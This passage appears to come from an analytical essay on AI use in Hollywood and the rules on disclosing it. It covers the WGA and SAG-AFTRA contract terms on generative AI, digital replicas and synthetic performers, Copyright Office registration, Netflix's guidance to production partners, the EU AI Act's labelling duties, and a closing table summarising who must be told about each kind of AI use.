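An announcement about AI that pleases investors may put off ticket buyers. Litman reports that Google DeepMind's investment in A24 provoked a backlash from the studio's fans, and that A24 responded with a statement. A company in that position would like to tell only its investors about AI, but that is hard when its audience reads the same news. AI performers would be especially hard to advertise. In a survey that NRG ran with TheWrap, 56% of people said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, and only 7% thought they already were.

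Rejecting AI is also good publicity with viewers who dislike it, though the filmmakers who do so may be entirely sincere. The credits of A24's own horror film *Heretic* (2024) said that its makers had used no generative AI, and those of the television series *Pluribus* (2025) said that humans had made the show. According to Snow, the actor Justine Bateman started a festival for films made without AI. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that Nolan, the director of *The Odyssey* and president of the Directors Guild, rejected AI and praised the practical ingenuity of the young director of *Backrooms* while that film was still a recent hit.

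The discovery of 12 AI-generated skylines would do more damage to a film with a "no AI" credit than to one without it, even if the producer honestly didn't know what a vendor's freelancer had done. A careful producer would promise something narrower, such as that people wrote every line and played every part. Viewers can't check that promise either, so a dishonest producer can make it just as easily, and an honest one gets less benefit from it than the work deserves.

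## When contracts and laws require disclosure

In the United States, almost no rule requires a studio to tell cinema audiences that a film used AI, but many require it to tell others, such as a writer, an actor, a union or the US Copyright Office. Some of these disclosures are confidential. A studio can therefore follow every rule without telling viewers anything, which is one reason outsiders find Min's claim so hard to check.

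### Writers and their employers

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) was on strike for 148 days in 2023. The law firm DLA Piper (2023) dates the agreement that ended the strike to 25 September. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints Article 72 of the contract. The article deals mainly with generative AI, and its definition of that term excludes "traditional AI" such as effects software.

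If a studio gives a writer an unpublished screenplay to rewrite and a chatbot wrote it, the studio must tell her so. It must also pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, rather than a rewrite fee, and the chatbot's draft can't reduce her writing credit. The pay rule gives a studio a reason to pass the draft off as a person's work, because a writer who doesn't know about the chatbot can't claim the higher fee.

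The WGA reads this duty broadly. *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, its guide for members, says that employers must disclose AI-generated notes too. But the clause covers written material that the writer is instructed to use as the basis for a script, and a studio could argue that notes criticizing the second act don't qualify.

Writers also have to disclose their AI use to their employers, because they need the company's consent before using generative AI. The company can refuse, for instance if the use might weaken its copyright, but it can't require writers to use ChatGPT. The consent rule has no exception for brainstorming. If Min is right that no screenwriter starts writing without a chatbot, either studios are giving consent very often or writers are routinely breaking their contracts. Writers who are in breach have a stronger reason than embarrassment to deny using AI. The rule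 has less force for scripts that a writer finishes before any company is involved, although the buyer's AI policies apply to the purchase.

Article 72 sets no fine of its own, so a dispute would go through the contract's ordinary grievance and arbitration procedure. If the guild asks, each company must also meet with it at least twice a year to discuss the company's use of generative AI in developing and producing films. Confidentiality agreements can cover these meetings, so the guild may already know some of what Min says studios are hiding but not be free to publish it.

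### Actors and their replicas

The actors' union suspended its strike on 9 November 2023 (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). The terms it won, set out in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), deal at length with digital replicas, which are copies of a performer's voice or likeness that can put the performer in a scene they never acted. A producer who wants to do this must get the actor's written consent, with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. If the actor has died without giving consent, the producer must ask whoever represents the actor's rights. The replica rules don't depend on the label "generative AI", so the two sides can apply them without agreeing on what that term means.

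Producers have more freedom to alter a performance that an actor actually gave. They need the actor's consent to change recorded footage or sound unless the result stays substantially as performed or scripted. Noise reduction, cosmetic fixes and changes of pitch or tone are also exempt. Under this wording, a producer could argue that de-ageing an actor requires no consent if every line and gesture stays the same. Correcting a few vowels, as the makers of *The Brutalist* did, would be even easier to defend. An arbitrator might disagree, so a careful producer would still ask.

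Extras normally get 48 hours' notice before a production scans them, and must consent. The producer can't use the scans to avoid hiring the number of extras the contract requires. But the replica rules for extras don't apply to "tiling", the old technique of repeating footage of the same people to fill a stadium.

The contract has separate rules for synthetic performers, which are invented figures that look human but resemble no identifiable actor and are not voiced or played by a person. A producer who gives one a human role that a union actor would otherwise have played must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over any payment. The union can take a breach to arbitration, but the arbitrator can award only money and could not order the producer to cut the scene. None of these clauses requires the producer to tell the audience that it used AI.

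### What changed in 2026

The writers' new contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps the 2023 protections, according to the WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, and adds one disclosure requirement. Under the memorandum of agreement (WGA, 2026), a company must notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts, for payment, to an unaffiliated company that will use them to train a commercial AI system open to the public.

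Each of those conditions leaves something out. Netflix owns the AI toolmaker InterPositive, so it could apparently train InterPositive's tools on scripts it owns without triggering the clause. There is no evidence here that it has. If it had, the guild would have to learn about it at one of the confidential meetings.

Actors got more in their contract, which runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030 and was approved by 91.4% of voters, according to Screen Daily (2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several changes to the rules on replicas. Producers can now build a replica from a film's ordinary footage without scanning anyone, and the new terms give those replicas the same protection as scanned ones.

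The meaning of "scripted" has also changed. Under the 2023 wording, a producer could write new lines after filming, alter the actor's mouth and voice to match, and claim that the scene was still as scripted. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day she performed the scene. Producers must also have a business reason for asking to scan an actor, though they don't have to volunteer it.

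Under the 2023 contract, a producer could use a replica to dub an actor into another language without asking. The new contract reverses this, but only for films that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. The old rule still applies to a film that starts shooting in June 2027, even if the distributor orders the dubbing a year later.

Producers declared that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They must show this by comparison with both an actor in person and a digital replica. If they break the terms, the union can seek damages greater than an actor's pay for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites insiders who said the contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argued that this uncertainty is a deterrent.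 He expected bargaining and possible arbitration to take about a month, which a production would have to fit into its schedule. He may be right about an ordinary supporting role, but a studio building a whole series around a synthetic star could easily plan for a month's delay.

The union had been expected to seek a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood, that would have charged producers an actor's normal pay for each synthetic role. Two anonymous studio sources told TheWrap that the studios refused because their use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The new notice rule will let at least the union test such assurances.

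### What applicants tell the Copyright Office

American copyright protects only what people create. In February 2023 the Copyright Office decided that the author of a graphic novel could copyright her text and her arrangement of the pages, but not the individual pictures, which she had made with Midjourney. The following month, the office issued guidance requiring applicants, usually the studio in the case of a studio film, to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, exclude it from their claim and briefly explain what people contributed.

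Registration is voluntary, so this disclosure has no fixed date. But few studios would skip registration, because the owner of an American film must register it before suing anyone for copying it. To claim the statutory damages that make such lawsuits worthwhile, the owner must normally have registered the film before the copying began.

Federal law allows a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly making a false statement about a material fact in a copyright registration application. A court can also disregard a registration if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. For a studio in the middle of a piracy case, that would be much worse than the fine. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that honest mistakes of fact or law don't invalidate a registration, but added that wilful blindness can be evidence of knowledge. The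 producer who had no idea that a freelancer had generated 12 skylines would probably be safe under that ruling, but her defence would be weaker if she had told her vendors not to tell her about their use of AI.

The rules give a studio reasons both to keep records and to limit its use of AI. In lecture slides on the Office's later report, Blaszczyk lists its main conclusions: using AI to assist a human creator doesn't affect protection, prompts alone don't give a person enough control with current technology, and the Office judges mixed cases one at a time. Sketches, layered files and successive drafts are worth saving because they can show which choices a person made. If nobody made enough of those choices, competitors may be free to copy the result. A studio can accept that risk for a skyline, but it would be much more reluctant to generate a cartoon hero it hopes to use on merchandise.

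The Copyright Office's records are open to the public, so registration comes closer to public disclosure than any other American rule described here. Someone testing Min's claim about the best picture nominees could look up each film and see whether the studio had excluded any AI-generated material from its copyright claim. An exclusion would be strong evidence that the film used AI, but the lack of one would mean little, because applicants don't have to report a chatbot's notes, a discarded sketch or noise removal.

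### Netflix's rules for its partners

Contracts between companies can require more disclosure than the law does. In guidance from August 2025, Netflix asks its production partners to tell their Netflix contact about any planned use of generative AI before the work starts. For low-risk uses, telling the contact may be enough. A partner needs written approval if the output will appear in the finished programme or involves an actor's likeness, personal data or someone else's intellectual property.

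Netflix considers a use low-risk if, among other things, the material is temporary, the tool doesn't train on the production's files, and nobody uses it to replace an actor's performance or other union work without consent. A designer who generates a few pictures of a possible set can probably mention it and keep working, while a vendor that wants to put a generated skyline in the final shot has to wait for an answer.

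The guidance names no penalty, so Netflix would presumably rely on its contract with the producer to enforce the rules. It does warn that careless use of AI can mislead viewers. Axios' *Hollywood's AI disclosure dilemma* reported in 2024 that Netflix's own true-crime documentary *What Jennifer Did* contained images that appeared to be AI-generated or altered. Yet the rules mostly require partners to inform Netflix, which then decides what to tell subscribers.

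### Labels that the public can see

A New York law requires a public label, but only on advertisements. Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement that they know contains a synthetic performer must disclose this conspicuously. The civil penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. These sums are small for a film studio, and the law largely doesn't affect studios because it exempts advertisements for films, television programmes and other expressive works if the synthetic performer appears in the work in a similar way. It also exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI only to translate a human performer's speech.

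Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 terms for commercials, a producer who adds a synthetic performer to a commercial with at least one human principal on camera must pay 1.5 session fees within 30 days of its first airing (DLA Piper, 2025). This payment is close to the Tilly Tax that film studios refused.

The EU's AI Act goes much further. Its labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and they cover companies outside Europe if people in the EU see the results, so a Hollywood film opening in Paris can fall under them. Companies that supply AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to do this. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt. An artist who blends a marked skyline into a larger shot may well destroy the mark, so it is unlikely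 to help cinema audiences much.

Anyone who uses a generator professionally has a separate duty to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Makers of artistic and fictional works must still disclose that such material exists, but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The Act also requires that people get this information by the time they first encounter the material, so an opening card or a note on a streaming page looks safer than a line at the end of the credits.

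Authorities can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It is less clear who would pay, since the generator's user might be an effects vendor, the studio that hired it, or both.

The definition also produces odd results because it requires content to resemble something that exists. It could cover a generated view of Manhattan but not a generated planet. On a literal reading, the Act could require a notice when AI makes Tom Hanks look younger, but not for Tilly Norwood, a performer who never existed. Nor does it require a label on a thriller screenplay written by a chatbot, because its rule on text covers only writing published to inform people about matters of public interest.

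The WGA supports the Protecting Consumers From Deceptive AI Act, which was introduced in Congress in April 2026 and would help develop technical standards for identifying and labelling AI-generated content.

### The Kennedy group's framework

Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin's group first met at the artist Refik Anadol's Los Angeles studio and later moved to the American Film Institute. According to The Ankler, its discussions led to a 120-person event in August 2026, where the group produced its first public document, *Human Generative Workflows*. Most participants remain anonymous, but those named include Anadol and Mira Lane, a Google vice-president. Janice Min and her colleague Richard Rushfield moderated some of the sessions, as The Ankler (2026) told subscribers, so Min was closer to these discussions than an ordinary invited journalist.

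The group asks the industry to describe how people used AI in a film instead of arguing about whether they used it. According to the website Magpie, the group gives a view on copyright for each of the document's three categories. It regards work done with embedded tools as protected, along with work done with generative models under an artist's close control. It thinks material generated from prompts alone probably isn't protected. The group hopes these categories will help people negotiate contracts and credits.

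The middle category is the doubtful one. The Copyright Office decides such cases individually, so a studio can't secure protection by calling its process a "human generative workflow". The group's main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, an animated short made with a Google image model. A Google executive took part in the discussions, and Google gains if studios believe they will own what they make with its tools. The category may still be useful, but Google's interest is a reason to wait for rulings on actual films.

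The framework binds nobody. Neither account of it mentions signatories, a deadline, a penalty or anyone to check compliance, and a studio could praise it publicly without changing any of its forms. It could still have some effect if lawyers copied its definitions into enforceable contracts.

### Can anyone separate the machine's work from the artist's?

People who oppose disclosure rules say labeling is impractical because AI and human work are too mixed. As Axios pointed out, generated media nearly always involve some human input, which a yes-or-no label can't show. The horror film *Late Night with the Devil* used AI for three still images. A "made with AI" notice would put it in the same class as *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, in which every image came from a generator.

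Guan (2026) argues in *Reconstructing Originality in Human–AI Collaboration under US Copyright Law* that US copyright law has no workable test for the common cases in which authors guide, edit or select what a model produces. Skaist (2026), in *Copyrightability and Scope of Protection for AI-Assisted Works*, calls this area "the unaddressed middle". Sng (2025), in *Stay Original*, wants the Copyright Office to take a different approach to its disclosure requirement.

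Nobody can say what percentage of a heavily reworked shot is human, so one approach is to ask narrower questions that a producer can answer, such as whether the shot puts an actor in a scene she never performed. The actors' contract already works this way. Another approach is to ask people to record their work as they do it. An artist who notes "sky from an image generator, repainted by hand" beside a shot number doesn't have to decide who the author was. A producer could then tell the public that 12 shots contain generated backgrounds, which is more informative and less alarming than a label.

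Keeping records takes time and money, and a freelancer who is willing to break the rules can also leave a line out of the log. But that is an enforcement problem, and safety forms and expense claims have it too. The case against requiring records is much stronger for screenplays. A writer may ask a chatbot ten questions, reject nine answers and let the tenth change the ending without copying a word. She could report that she used a chatbot, but nobody, including her, could reliably say how much of the ending it was responsible for.

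The table applies these rules to an American film that uses guild writers and actors and opens in Europe after August 2026. "Copyright record" means that a studio registering the work must exclude the material if there is more than a trivial amount of it. The table omits the Academy's rules because they apply only to films seeking Oscars.

| Use, from script to final mix | Must anyone tell the public? | Must anyone tell a contract partner? |
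|---|---|---|
| Writer consults a chatbot, no text survives | No | Yes, the writer needs the studio's consent |
| Generated text in the script | Copyright record only | Yes, the writer needs consent; a studio that supplies such text as the basis for a script must tell the writer |
| Scheduling and budgeting software | No | Generally nobody |
| Generated planning images | No | On Netflix productions, yes; elsewhere it depends on the contract |
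| Noise removal, rotoscoping, stabilisation | No | Generally nobody |
| Generated backgrounds and crowds in the finished film | In the EU, if they count as deepfakes; copyright record | On Netflix productions, written approval; elsewhere it depends on the contract |
| Replica of an actor in a new scene | In the EU, probably; copyright record if AI-generated | Yes, the actor must consent |
| De-ageing or accent correction | In the EU, arguably | The actor, if the performance changes substantially |
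| Synthetic performer in a human role | In the EU, unclear; copyright record | Yes, SAG-AFTRA |
| Dubbing with a replica of the actor's voice | In the EU, probably | The actor, if filming starts on or after 1 July 2027 |
| Dialogue cleanup in the final mix | No | Generally nobody |
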